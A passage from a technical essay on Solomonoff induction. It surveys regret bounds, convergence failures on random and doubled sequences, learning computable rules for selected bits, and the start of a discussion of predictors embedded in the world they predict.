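Sterkenburg compares the move from reliability to optimality with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. His "straight rule" is to estimate the long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far. If a long-run frequency exists, the estimates converge to it, and if none exists, no method can find it. Sterkenburg notes that this argument did not convince people in the end. A standard objection is that countless other rules also converge to the long-run frequency but give very different estimates in the meantime.

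The defence of $M$ is stronger in one respect, since the regret bound holds at every finite time and not only in the limit. But it has a similar weakness, because every universal machine yields a predictor with the same kind of guarantee, and these predictors can make very different forecasts over a short run of data.

### Low regret without convergence

A stronger requirement is that $M$'s forecasts converge to the correct bits whenever some rival's do. $M$ meets this requirement for computable rivals, but only on sequences that Solomonoff's theorem already covers. If a computable rival's probability for the correct bit tends to one, it eventually stays above one half, and from then on a program can generate the sequence by running the rival and choosing the likelier bit. The sequence is therefore computable.

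Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. Each dominates the other, so their total losses always stay within a constant of each other, but one can keep doing better at some steps and worse at others, so that the differences cancel out.

The same thing can happen when the competing predictor is a fair coin. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure $\mu$ if $M$ never beats $\mu$ on it by more than some constant number of bits. This is equivalent to the betting definition used for $\Omega$, and $\mu$ produces such sequences with probability one. Dominance also prevents $M$ from falling far behind $\mu$, so their total losses stay close on a random sequence. However, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) constructs a universal predictor and a random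 sequence on which the predictor's forecasts do not converge to $\mu$'s.

The $n$th bit of their sequence, $\alpha$, is 0 if $M$ assigns a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ to the preceding bits followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. $M$'s probability for the first $n$ bits therefore never exceeds $2^{-n}$, so $M$ never does better on $\alpha$ than someone who always forecasts one half.

Now read $\alpha$ as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a uniformly random number begins with the digits $x$ and is smaller than $\alpha$. $Q$ is lower semicomputable because a program can approximate $\alpha$ from below. Suppose that we have seen the digits of $\alpha$ up to some point:

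- If the next digit is 0, every number that continues with a 1 instead is larger than $\alpha$. $Q$ therefore forecasts the 0 with certainty.
- If the next digit is 1, all the numbers that continue with a 0 are smaller than $\alpha$, but only some of those that continue with a 1 are. $Q$ therefore still gives 0 a probability of at least one half.

Hutter and Muchnik mix $Q$ with $M$, giving $Q$ eight ninths of the weight. The mixture is still universal because it contains $M$ with positive weight. But whenever the next two digits of $\alpha$ are 01, it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. This happens at about a quarter of all steps, since every two-digit pattern is equally common in a random sequence. Over a million steps, the mixture gains more than 100,000 bits on the fair coin at these steps, but loses all but a constant number of them at other steps.

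This does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because a fair coin produces $\alpha$ with probability zero. Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether a better universal predictor would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that none does, because every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence.

Predictors with a smaller set of hypotheses can avoid this problem. Hutter and Muchnik built one by mixing only measures and those semimeasures that lose no probability up to some length and then lose all of it. This predictor is lower semicomputable and converges on every random sequence. Its hypotheses include every computable measure, so its regret against each computable predictor is also bounded.

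Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, obtains convergence by choosing a single hypothesis at each step instead of mixing them. After a string $x$, the method finds the computable measure $Q$ with the lowest score

$$3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$$

and uses its forecast. The score is the length of the two-part description, $K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$, plus an extra penalty of $2K(Q)$ for complexity.

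Suppose the sequence is random for a computable law $P$. The winner's score can never exceed $P$'s, and the penalty rules out all but finitely many measures. Among those that remain, any measure for which the sequence is not random falls further and further behind until it can no longer win. A theorem of Vovk's then completes the proof: if a sequence is random for two computable measures, their forecasts on it converge to each other.

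The known error bound is much worse than Solomonoff's. For a law of $K$ bits, Milovanov bounds the total expected squared error by a constant times $K\,2^{1.5K}$. For a 20-bit law, the bound is about 21 billion, ignoring constants, compared with about 7 for $M$. Milovanov suspects the true figure is much lower. The method's guarantees apply only if some computable law fits the data.

### Worlds that are easy to describe but impossible to compute

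The regret bound compares $M$ with computable predictors that see the same data. It does not limit how much worse $M$ can do than an alien who uses a hidden halting oracle to predict, for example, the digits of $\Omega$.

Dai argues that choosing a prior that gives incomputable worlds some weight cannot fully solve the problem, because any fixed formal prior gives too little weight to some incomputable world with a short description. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words". For any given prior, "the first object to which this prior assigns less than some extremely small probability" is a short description of an object, so that object seems to deserve a higher probability than the prior gives it.

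At least one string of a million bits has a probability of at most $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ under $M$, because there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of that length and their probabilities sum to at most one. If a device in the world printed the first such string in alphabetical order, $M$ would lose at least a million bits on it. A prior that weighted worlds by the length of their descriptions, whether or not a program could use them, might lose only a few hundred. But the same construction would give a different string on which the new prior would lose at least a million bits. Hutter and Muchnik's $\alpha$ is an infinite example for $M$, since one short rule defines it and $M$ never does better on it than guessing.

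Dai gives a second argument, which applies to priors whose hypotheses are logical statements instead of programs. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose aliens claim to have a device that tells the true sentences of such a language from the false ones. A prior whose hypotheses are all statements in that language gives their claim zero probability, whereas a person might give it a small chance.

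One commenter on Dai's post replies that a phrase nobody can use to compute a string does not describe it. Dai answers that we cannot be certain that physics rules out a device that would find the string. Another commenter accepts that every formal prior has this blind spot, and suggests treating the incomputable sequence as random, with estimates that converge to 50%. Hutter and Muchnik show that a universal predictor's estimates need not converge when the sequence is random, though its total loss stays within a constant of the guesser's.

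A third reply is that zero probability may be correct. If a device could report every truth about the universe containing it, asking it about its own answers could produce a version of the liar paradox. Dai responds that the imagined device reports only on a particular logic, which need not be able to describe the device or its universe.

Dai's objection is strongest against $M$ as an account of what to believe. People can wonder whether the world contains a halting oracle, and none of $M$'s hypotheses fully expresses that possibility. The objection is weaker against the claim that $M$ predicts as well as we could. A person who correctly believes that a device prints the digits of $\Omega$ still cannot work out the next million digits, and so gains no lasting advantage over $M$ in predicting them.

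### Adding an oracle

Another response is to give the predictor a halting oracle. Let $M'$ be the universal mixture over all semimeasures that a program with a halting oracle can approximate from below. One of these semimeasures assigns probability one to the digits of $\Omega$, so the total loss of $M'$ on $\Omega$ never exceeds a constant.

However, a halting oracle cannot determine which programs halt if those programs can also use it. The halting probability of these more powerful programs has digits that are random even for gamblers who have the first oracle, so $M'$ loses about a million bits on the first million digits. A stronger oracle would solve this problem, but the same problem would arise one level higher, for programs that use the stronger oracle. Logicians call this series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy.

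Sterkenburg also asks at which level of computability a class of predictors could include a predictor that is universal for that class. The class of computable predictors excludes $M$, by Putnam's argument. $M$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, but a predictor has to supply forecasts, which are ratios such as $M(x1)/M(x)$, and these are not lower semicomputable.

To see why, suppose that a program could approximate $M$'s forecasts from below. It could then search for a run of 1s long enough that $M$ gives another 1 a probability above one half. It would always find one, because $M$ learns any sequence that ends in 1s forever. The program could print that run, then a 0, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence on which $M$ infinitely often gives the wrong bit a probability above one half, which is impossible.

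$M$'s forecasts are limit-computable, but no limit-computable predictor can match all the others, because a program with a halting oracle can work out any such predictor's forecasts and choose each bit against them. Sterkenburg notes that the same kind of argument works at every higher level. Sterkenburg had already concluded in *Universal prediction* (2018) that Solomonoff's definition does not give a universal prediction method. That seems right if a method must be something its users could carry out. The regret bound still holds, but it compares computable predictors with an ideal that none of them can equal.

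### Approximations can disagree

Defenders often answer that we can use $M$ as an ideal and approximate it, for example by limiting the running time of each program. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who does this must decide when to stop improving an estimate and make a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. If no program can make that decision, a person could no longer carry out the approximation mechanically.

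Sterkenburg reports a related dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot simply combine their replies to two complaints. The first complaint is that the forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that, if the source is computable, the forecasts from different machines converge to each other with probability one. The second complaint is that nobody can compute the forecasts, and defenders reply that we can approximate them. But the approximations for different machines need not converge to each other.

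For example, two approximations might have different time limits, with only the first limit long enough to include a slow program that prints a complicated sequence. If that program produces the data, the first approximation soon gives each correct bit a probability near one. The second may keep giving each bit a probability of one half, in which case the two forecasts never converge, however much data they share.

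A defender could say that the approximations are only tools for estimating the forecasts of one true, incomputable prior, so disagreement between them is ordinary measurement error. But if everything a physical forecaster can do is computable, it is unclear what would make an incomputable prior the one the forecaster really has.

The advice to approximate $M$ is also little help in choosing an approximation. Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of some universal predictor, given a suitable machine and suitable limits. A computable mixture over a particular list of predictors still has a more modest guarantee of bounded regret against every predictor on the list, on every sequence. Its users have to choose the list and are responsible for what it leaves out.

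### If any predictor works, some mixture does

No list of hypotheses is complete, and replacing mixtures with another kind of predictor would not solve this problem. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, considered arbitrary families of sources, computable or not. He proved, for two definitions of success, that if some predictor works for every source in a family, then so does a mixture of countably many members of that family.

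In the strong version, a predictor $\rho$ works for a source $\mu$ if its probabilities for all future events, however distant, converge to the true ones. More exactly, the largest difference between $\rho$'s and $\mu$'s probabilities for any event, given the data so far, goes to zero with $\mu$-probability one. In the weak version, only the expected extra log loss per bit has to vanish:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})}\Big]\ \to\ 0.$$

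This second condition allows bad forecasts to recur forever, as long as they become rare enough.

The proof of the strong version picks the members of the mixture one at a time. If $\rho$ works for $\mu$, then $\rho$ must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $\mu$. Each source in the family therefore has a set of typical sequences to which $\rho$ gives positive probability. The proof starts with a source whose set has nearly the largest probability under $\rho$, then repeatedly picks one whose set adds nearly as much probability as possible to the sets already chosen. The total cannot exceed one, so the additions shrink to zero. After countably many choices, the sets of the remaining sources add no probability under $\rho$, and a mixture of the chosen sources works for the whole family. The weak version uses a similar selection separately for strings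 of each length.

The choice of definition matters even for coins. No predictor works for every coin in the strong sense, but a mixture of the coins with rational biases works for all of them in the weak sense.

Ryabko extends this to all stationary sources, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. For any such source, a forecaster who looks at only the last $k$ bits can get as close as we like to the lowest possible loss per bit, if $k$ is large enough. Rules with rational probabilities can approximate that forecaster's rule, and there are only countably many of them. Mixing them with computable weights gives a computable predictor, which $M$ dominates. $M$'s expected extra loss per bit therefore goes to zero on every stationary source, including the incomputable ones.

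In the weak version, whether a mixture predicts well can depend on its weights. Ryabko gives an example in which hypothesis $k$ predicts $k$ zeros followed by 1s forever, and the source produces only 0s. No hypothesis is true, but after $n$ zeros the hypotheses with $k\ge n$ still fit the data. Over a million bits, the mixture's total loss is about 21 bits if the weights are proportional to $1/k^2$, but 999,999 bits if they are $2^{-k}$, which is about the same as guessing.

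Sterkenburg's point that any positive weights suffice therefore applies only to sources inside the mixture. Weights based on description length would work well in this example, because specifying $k$ takes at most about $2\log_2 k$ bits plus a constant. Short descriptions therefore have some value that the argument from dominance leaves out.

Ryabko also gives a test for whether a family is small enough to predict. The test sums, over all strings of length $n$, the highest probability that any source in the family gives the string. For coins and $n=2$, the strings 00 and 11 contribute 1 each, and 01 and 10 contribute 1/4 each, so the sum is 2.5. If the sum grows more slowly than exponentially in $n$, some predictor works for the whole family in the weak sense. For coins, the sum grows only as a power of $n$.

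Prediction is sometimes possible even when the sum grows faster. A source that repeats a fixed string of $n$ bits forever, from a random starting point, is stationary and begins with that string with probability at least $1/n$. The sum for stationary sources is therefore at least $2^n/n$, yet $M$ works for all of them. The sum for the family of all deterministic sequences is $2^n$, and no predictor works for that whole family. If the sequence need not be computable, Putnam's construction gives, for any predictor, computable or not, a sequence on which it fails.

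## Can the predictor find a computable rule inside an otherwise arbitrary sequence?

Writing each bit of an infinite sequence twice turns 0110 into 00111100. If the original sequence is arbitrary, Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover the doubled one, even though every second bit is easy to predict. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, remarks that every child would soon notice the repetition, and lists as an open problem whether Solomonoff induction would detect it too.

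Lattimore and colleagues answered the question two years later, after what they say were six years of attempts by experts. The normalised universal predictor $M_{\text{norm}}$ learns to predict the repeated bits, and more generally any bits that a computable rule determines. The plain predictor $M$ also eventually gives the right bit a higher probability than the wrong one, but that probability may not converge to 1.

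Labelling images raises the same problem. Suppose the sequence consists of pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a code for the character it shows. A fairly simple rule may give the code for each picture, but there is no reason to think that a simple law, or even a computable one, produces the pictures. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule should be easy to learn, but it is not clear what a realistic probability law for films would be.

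A computable law for the films would not help much either, because Solomonoff's error bound grows with the description length of the law for the whole sequence. If the labelling rule takes 20 bits and the law for the films takes a million bits, the bound on the total squared error is about 347,000, compared with about 7 if a 20-bit law covered the whole sequence. Only the selected bits, those for which the rule makes a forecast, matter here. We want a guarantee that depends on the rule and not on the complexity of everything else.

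### Why low regret is not enough

The copies add at most a constant number of bits to $M$'s total loss on the original sequence, because a short program can double the output of any other program.

This does not show that $M$ predicts the copies well. $M$ might predict the first bit of each pair better than it predicts the same bit in the original sequence, and that gain could offset its loss on the copies. Over a million pairs, for example, $M$ could have 1,000 bits less loss on the first bits and 1,000 bits of loss on the copies without violating the regret bound.

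To rule this out, we could compare $M$ with a rival that uses the rule for the copies and $M$'s own forecasts for all the other bits. Both have the same loss on the other bits, so $M$'s regret against this rival equals $M$'s total loss on the copies. If the rival were one of $M$'s hypotheses, dominance would bound that loss for all time, which would solve the problem.

The rival is not one of $M$'s hypotheses, because they are all lower semicomputable and $M$'s forecasts are not.

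For a simpler set of rules, the same idea works well. Machine-learning researchers use the name "sleeping expert" for a forecaster that makes forecasts only at some steps. Suppose that expert $i$ has weight $w_i$, that the weights sum to one, and that every sleeping expert copies the predictor's own forecast $p$. If $W$ is the total weight of the experts who are awake, the predictor's forecast must satisfy

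$$p=\sum_{i\text{ awake}}w_i\,p_i+(1-W)\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac1W\sum_{i\text{ awake}}w_i\,p_i.$$

The forecast is the weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts. Dominance then implies that, over the steps when expert $i$ is awake, the predictor's total loss is at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits more than the expert's.

To use this formula, a program has to know which experts are awake. *Subsequence Induction (draft)* sets a deadline and counts a machine as asleep if it has not produced a forecast by then. $M$'s hypotheses have no deadline, and no program can tell in general whether one that has produced no output ever will. Chiang and Wyeth argue in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior* that $M$ therefore has only a weak form of the guarantee. It can compete with a simple schedule of experts if each predicts its own stretch of the data without using what came before.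 This does not cover a rule for copying bits, which has to use what came before.

### A program that breaks the rule must specify where

Lattimore and colleagues took an approach that does not need a rival. Their rule $f$ reads the history and returns 0, 1 or no forecast. It must be total, so its program must halt with one of these answers on every finite string, including strings that never occur. If $f$ makes infinitely many forecasts on a sequence and all of them are correct, then the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ assigns to the correct bit at those steps tends to one, whatever the other bits are.

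Therefore, from some point on, whenever the rule predicts a bit, $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives that bit the higher probability. $M_{\text{norm}}$ does not need to be given the rule or the positions of the bits it covers. The theorem also applies to a rule that makes finitely many errors, because a longer program can list the exceptions.

The idea of the proof is that $M$'s weight on the wrong bit comes from programs that follow the rule up to this step and then break it. Each such program in effect specifies the place where it breaks the rule, and most places take many bits to specify.

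1. **Cut each output where it breaks the rule.** Run all programs side by side and compare their outputs with $f$. When an output first contradicts $f$, record the program together with its output up to and including the offending bit. This step requires $f$ to be total, since otherwise the comparison might never finish.
2. **Discard duplicates.** If a program $p$ is the beginning of a longer program $q$, then $q$ prints everything that $p$ prints. Both therefore break the rule at the same bit, and step 1 records the same string for both. Keep only $p$. Now no program on the list is the beginning of another, so a run of coin flips can begin with at most one of them. The sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the whole list is therefore at most one.
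3. **Compare the weights with description lengths.** Let $P(y)$ be the total weight of the programs on the list whose recorded string is $y$. These weights sum to at most one over all strings of all lengths, and a program can approximate them from below. A standard theorem then says that $P(y)$ is at most a constant times $2^{-K(y)}$, where $K(y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ and halts.
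4. **Apply this to the wrong bit.** Let $x$ be the true sequence up to and including a selected bit, and let $x'$ be the same string with its last bit flipped. Since $x'$ obeys the rule until its last bit, every program that contributes to $M(x')$ is on the list with $x'$ as its recorded string. So $M(x')=P(x')$, which is at most a constant times $2^{-K(x')}$. Flipping the last bit of a string takes only a short program, so $K(x')$ and $K(x)$ differ by at most a constant. For some constant $C$,

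$$M_{\text{norm}}(\text{wrong bit})=\frac{M(x')}{M(x)+M(x')}\ \le\ C\,\frac{2^{-K(x)}}{M(x)}.$$

5. **Let the string grow.** Along every infinite sequence, the ratio $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$ tends to zero, and so does the probability of the wrong bit. (The last line of the published proof gives this limit as 1, which is a misprint.)

The numerator of the ratio in step 5 is roughly the probability that a random program prints $x$ and halts. The denominator, $M(x)$, is the probability that it prints $x$, whatever it does next. When $x$ is a string of zeros, $M(x)$ never falls below a fixed positive number, because one short program prints zeros forever. A program that prints exactly $n$ zeros and halts has to specify $n$, which takes about 20 bits or more for most values of $n$ near a million. So for $n$ near a million, the ratio is usually around one in a million, up to a constant factor.

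Andreev and Kumok's *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014) mentions the strings that consist of $n$ zeros followed by a 1, for which the ratio stays above a fixed constant however large $n$ is. This does not contradict step 5, because no infinite sequence can begin with more than one of these strings.

### Replacing an unpublished lemma

For years, step 5 relied on a proof in an unpublished 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Lattimore and colleagues cite it as a private communication. Andreev and Kumok thank Miller for sending them a copy, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version.

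Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since found another proof of convergence, which also shows how fast the errors shrink. The proof uses a game between Alice and Bob on the tree of all finite strings. Alice places weights on strings, and her total may not exceed one. Bob starts with one unit of flow at the top of the tree and decides how much to send down each branch. Both may increase their numbers but never reduce them. Alice tries to find a branch on which her weights are often large compared with Bob's flow.

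Suppose Bob wants every branch to have fewer than $C$ strings whose weight exceeds $1/C$ times the flow reaching them. He does nothing until some branch has $C$ such strings. Then he sends just enough extra flow down to the lowest of them to bring one of the strings back to the limit. The extra flow passes through all $C$ strings, so each unit of it cancels $1/C$ of a unit of excess weight at each string, or one unit in total. Alice has only one unit of weight to distribute, so Bob never needs more than one unit of flow.

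Bob can also use this strategy for the limits 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at the same time, if he allows slightly more exceptions. Then fewer than $i(i+1)2^i$ strings on any branch have a ratio above $2^{-i}$. For a limit of about 0.001, where $i=10$, that means fewer than 112,640 strings. The bound on the number of exceptions roughly doubles each time the limit halves, while the square of the limit falls by a factor of four, so the squares of all the ratios on a branch have a finite sum.

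The game applies to prediction when Alice's weight on each history is $M$'s probability for that history followed by the bit that breaks the rule. Bob sends the flow that reaches the history to the bit that the rule predicts. A program can carry out his strategy, so the flow is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and $M$ dominates it. It follows that $M_{\text{norm}}$'s errors on the selected bits, meaning the probabilities it gives to the wrong bit, have a finite sum of squares and so tend to zero.

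The game also gives a proof of the unpublished lemma. If Alice's weights are $2^{-K(x)}$, up to a constant factor, Bob's strategy implies that the squares of the ratios $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$ have a finite sum along every infinite sequence. The ratios therefore tend to zero, so the 2011 proof no longer depends on a private note.

### The total error can be infinite

When a computable law determines the whole sequence, the sum of $M$'s errors is finite, at most about 14 for a 20-bit law. Lattimore and colleagues hoped that when a rule determines only selected bits, the errors on those bits would have a similar bound, proportional to the rule's description length.

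Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound exists, even for the rule that every even bit is 0. For infinitely many strings that obey this rule, the total error on the even bits is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log n}{(\log\log n)^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the string. This grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms the formula gives about 1.1 for a million bits and only 4.7 for $10^{100}$ bits.

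For doubled sequences, the total can be infinite on a single sequence. $M_{\text{norm}}$'s error on each copy is within constant factors of the ratio in step 5, $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$, where $x$ is now the original, undoubled string. The lower bound holds because any program that prints $x$ and halts can be turned into a slightly longer one that prints the doubled string with its last copy wrong.

Andreev and Kumok constructed a sequence on which these ratios have an infinite sum. A program can list the positions of its 1s, as it can for the halting answers. On the doubled version of this sequence, $M_{\text{norm}}$'s errors tend to zero, but their sum is infinite. Its total loss on the copies is also infinite, since the loss at each step is at least as large as the error.

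The known error bounds are also much larger for rules than for complete laws. For a rule with a $k$-bit program, Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the total squared error by a constant times $k^4\,4^k$. This bound is exponential because $M$ gives Bob's flow a share of only about $2^{-k}$, and dividing by this share can multiply each error by about $2^k$. In Solomonoff's proof, a logarithm turns the same factor into $k$ bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound that grows only as a power of $k$ is possible in general.

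If the labelling rule has a $k$-bit program that runs within some fixed computable time limit, the predictor's total squared error on the labels is at most a constant times $k^3(\log k)^4$. The constant depends on the time limit.

Labelling rules are easier to learn because they all make forecasts at the same steps. The old halving algorithm uses this fact by predicting the label given by most of the rules that still fit the data. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so with a million rules it makes at most about 20 mistakes. The proof similarly divides the candidate rules into $k$ groups. It would not work for rules in general, since some may make forecasts at steps where others make none.

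Bauwens and Kuznetsov instead consider a universal predictor that takes each image as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its hypotheses are programs that turn images into labels, so the images add nothing to the loss and the original dominance argument applies again. The total error is at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant for any sequence of images. AIXI likewise takes its own actions as given instead of predicting them.

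The table gives the bounds for a 20-bit rule, ignoring constants. These constants can be large, so only the broad differences are meaningful.

| What the predictor faces | What the bound limits | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| A computable law that fixes every bit | Total error | 14 |
| A computable rule for selected bits | Total squared error | $1.8\times10^{17}$ |
| A labelling rule with a time limit | Total squared error on the labels | 2.8 million |
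| Any labelling rule, with the images taken as given | Total error on the labels | 14 |

The last predictor has the best guarantee for labelling, but its user has to say in advance which bits are inputs and which are labels. $M_{\text{norm}}$ doesn't need this information, so it can be used even when nobody knows where the regularities are.

### Rules that work only on the true sequence

The proof requires the rule to halt on every string, including strings that never occur. Lattimore and colleagues relax this condition, requiring the rule to halt only on every beginning of the actual sequence, whether or not it makes a forecast there.

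In one example, the sequence is a list of programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. The rule for finding each output bit is to run the program and wait for it to print. This always works on the actual sequence, because every program on the list prints something, but on other sequences the wait might never end.

Only step 1 of the proof has to change. We now add a program to the list only after $f$ has halted at every step of the program's output up to the break, each time giving either no forecast or one that matches the output. The broken strings that matter differ from the true sequence only in their last bit, and $f$ halts on everything before that bit, so the list still includes every relevant program.

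This extension applies even to Chaitin's number $\Omega$. Suppose one device prints the digits of $\Omega$ and, after each digit, another device prints whether a given program, no longer than the number of digits so far, will halt. A rule can work out the answer by running all programs until the total weight of those that have halted reaches the value of the digits printed so far.

If the digits were too large, the total would never reach them and the rule would run forever, so the original theorem does not cover this case. But the rule always halts on the true digits, so $M_{\text{norm}}$ learns to predict the answers about halting, even though the digits they depend on remain unpredictable.

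If the halting answers appear without the digits, neither version of the theorem applies. To predict bit $i$, we can run program $i$ and forecast a 1 if it halts. This rule's forecasts are always correct, but when the bit is 0, the rule runs forever without reporting that it has no forecast. A rule that made the same forecasts but halted at every step would solve the halting problem.

Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules of this kind in general, but they left the question open. $M$ still predicts this sequence very well overall, since its total loss grows only logarithmically. This slow growth limits how often $M$ can be badly wrong about the 1s, but does not show that its forecasts for them converge.

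### The plain predictor can expect the sequence to stop

The positive theorem is about $M_{\text{norm}}$. For $M$, Lattimore and colleagues prove that there is a doubled sequence on which the probability of the correct copy does not tend to one. This happens because $M$ assigns some probability to the sequence ending, and on some sequences this probability does not shrink.

The first step is to construct strings after which $M$ gives very little probability to either bit. For a given number $n$, the procedure starts with the empty string $z$ and approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the estimate for $z0$ or $z1$ rises above $2^{-n}$, it extends $z$ with the other bit. Each extension abandons a string with a weight of more than $2^{-n}$. The total weight of the abandoned strings is at most one, so there are fewer than $2^n$ extensions. After the last one, $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ are both at most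 $2^{-n}$.

However, $M(z)$ is much larger. A program that contains only the number $n$ and these instructions will print $z$ and then search forever without printing another bit. Specifying $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so for $n=100$, ignoring constants, $M(z)$ is at least about one in 10,000. $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ together are at most $2^{-99}$, so almost all of $M$'s weight on $z$ comes from programs that will never print another bit.

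They join strings of this kind end to end to form an infinite sequence. The bits before a new string can change the relevant probabilities only by a factor that depends on those bits. They choose each new string after the earlier bits are fixed, with $n$ large enough to overwhelm this factor. At the ends of the successive strings, the total probability that $M$ gives to the next bit being either 0 or 1 tends to zero.

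The last step is to double every bit. A fixed change turns each program that prints one of these beginnings and then stalls into one that prints the doubled version and stalls just before the last copy. This change adds a constant number of bits to the program. So infinitely often, programs that stall between a bit and its copy hold at least a fixed share of $M$'s weight, and the probability of the correct copy is below one by at least that share.

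The missing probability goes to neither bit. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability $M$ gives the correct copy always stays above some fixed positive number. The probability of the wrong copy tends to zero, because it is at most the rescaled probability, which also tends to zero. For illustration, at a bad step $M$ might give the correct copy a probability of 0.7 and the wrong copy 0.0001, with the rest missing. Rescaling would change the 0.7 to about 0.9999. Someone who uses $M$ only to guess the likelier bit will, from some point on, guess every copy correctly.

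The failure is more serious when measured by log loss. $M$ loses at least a fixed fraction of a bit on infinitely many copies, so its total loss on the copies is infinite. This confirms that the rival that uses $M$'s forecasts for the other bits is not among $M$'s hypotheses, because dominance would otherwise keep this loss finite. Doubling adds at most a constant to $M$'s total loss, so $M$ must offset its losses on the copies by predicting the first bits of the pairs better than it predicts the same bits in the original sequence.

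These results favour predicting with $M_{\text{norm}}$. The usual reason to prefer $M$ is that it is lower semicomputable, but the forecasts of both are only limit-computable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the negative theorem holds for only some universal semimeasures. If so, choosing the semimeasure carefully might also avoid the problem.

### Two devices that print the digits of Ω

Suppose device A prints the digits of $\Omega$ one at a time, and device B repeats each digit after A prints it. No computable hypothesis can predict A's digits with any lasting advantage over guessing. But a person watching both devices would soon ignore where the digits come from and use A to predict B.

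$M_{\text{norm}}$ learns to do this too, because copying the last digit is a total computable rule. Here its total error is even finite. Andreev and Kumok recall a known result, the ample excess lemma, which says that for a Martin-Löf random sequence the sum

$$\sum_{n}2^{\,n-K(x_{1:n})}$$

is finite. The digits of $\Omega$ are random in this sense, and $M$ gives their first $n$ digits a probability of at least a constant times $2^{-n}$. So the ratios $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$ also have a finite sum, and with them $M_{\text{norm}}$'s errors about device B.

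It does not matter that the digits are incomputable, and the same argument works for any random sequence. The rule would be just as easy to learn if device B printed the opposite digit or lagged a thousand digits behind.

For plain $M$, the negative theorem does not settle the matter, because it concerns a specially constructed sequence. But some universal predictors do fail to converge on these two devices. To see this, consider a hypothesis $\nu$ that works as follows:

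- After device A has printed $n$ digits and before B copies the last one, $\nu$ gives probability $2^{-n}$ to each string of digits that is no larger than the first $n$ digits of $\Omega$. It gives larger strings probability zero.
- When B makes the copy, $\nu$ keeps only the probability that it will need for A's next digit, and the rest disappears.

A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, because it can confirm that a string of digits is smaller than $\Omega$ by approximating $\Omega$ from below. On the true digits, if A's next digit will be a 0, the string that continues with a 1 is larger than $\Omega$, so half of the probability disappears at the copy and $\nu$ gives B's digit a probability of only one half. If A's next digit will be a 1, no probability disappears.

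Before each copy, then, $\nu$ still gives the true string a probability of $2^{-n}$, as much as any universal predictor does, up to a constant factor. Mixing $\nu$ with $M$ in equal parts gives another universal predictor. Whenever A's next digit is going to be a 0, which is about half the time, this predictor gives B's digit a probability below one by at least a fixed amount. But after rescaling, the probability it gives B's digit converges to one.

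### Rules that allow for chance

All of these results concern rules that are always right, or wrong only finitely often. Many real regularities have exceptions that never stop occurring. If the person labelling the images keeps making a mistake one time in a hundred forever, no deterministic rule for the labels fits the whole sequence. The natural description is a rule that gives the probability of each label, with the images still arbitrary.

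Lattimore and colleagues listed this case as their first open question and expected it to need a different approach. Their proof cuts each program's output at the bit that breaks the rule, but a single bit cannot break a rule that gives both labels some probability. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's game has the same limitation, because it also divides strings into those that obey the rule and those that do not.

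If an ordinary computable law produces both the images and the labels, Solomonoff's theorem covers the noisy labels. A predictor that takes the images as given can also learn the noisy labels, by the usual dominance argument. It is an open question whether $M_{\text{norm}}$ can learn them when the images are arbitrary, although *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves convergence for a predictor whose hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts.

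## What goes wrong when the world contains the predictor?

Solomonoff's theorem assumes the source runs on its own while the predictor watches. A real forecaster is part of the world, and its forecasts can affect what happens next, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic service predicts a jam there.

The convergence guarantee for the universal predictor $M$ still holds in some worlds that contain the predictor. A world might contain a computable approximation of $M$, an exact copy of $M$ that affects nothing anyone observes, a copy whose forecasts influence the next bit, or several predictors that forecast one another. An approximation or an unseen copy leaves the guarantee intact. It can fail when the observed bits depend on $M$'s exact forecasts, because no hypothesis in $M$ can reproduce those forecasts.

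### A computable approximation

Suppose a world runs some computable predictor $\rho$ at each step and applies a computable rule to $\rho$'s forecast to choose the next bit. A single program can compute the forecast and apply the rule, so the world is computable, and $M$ learns to predict it as usual.

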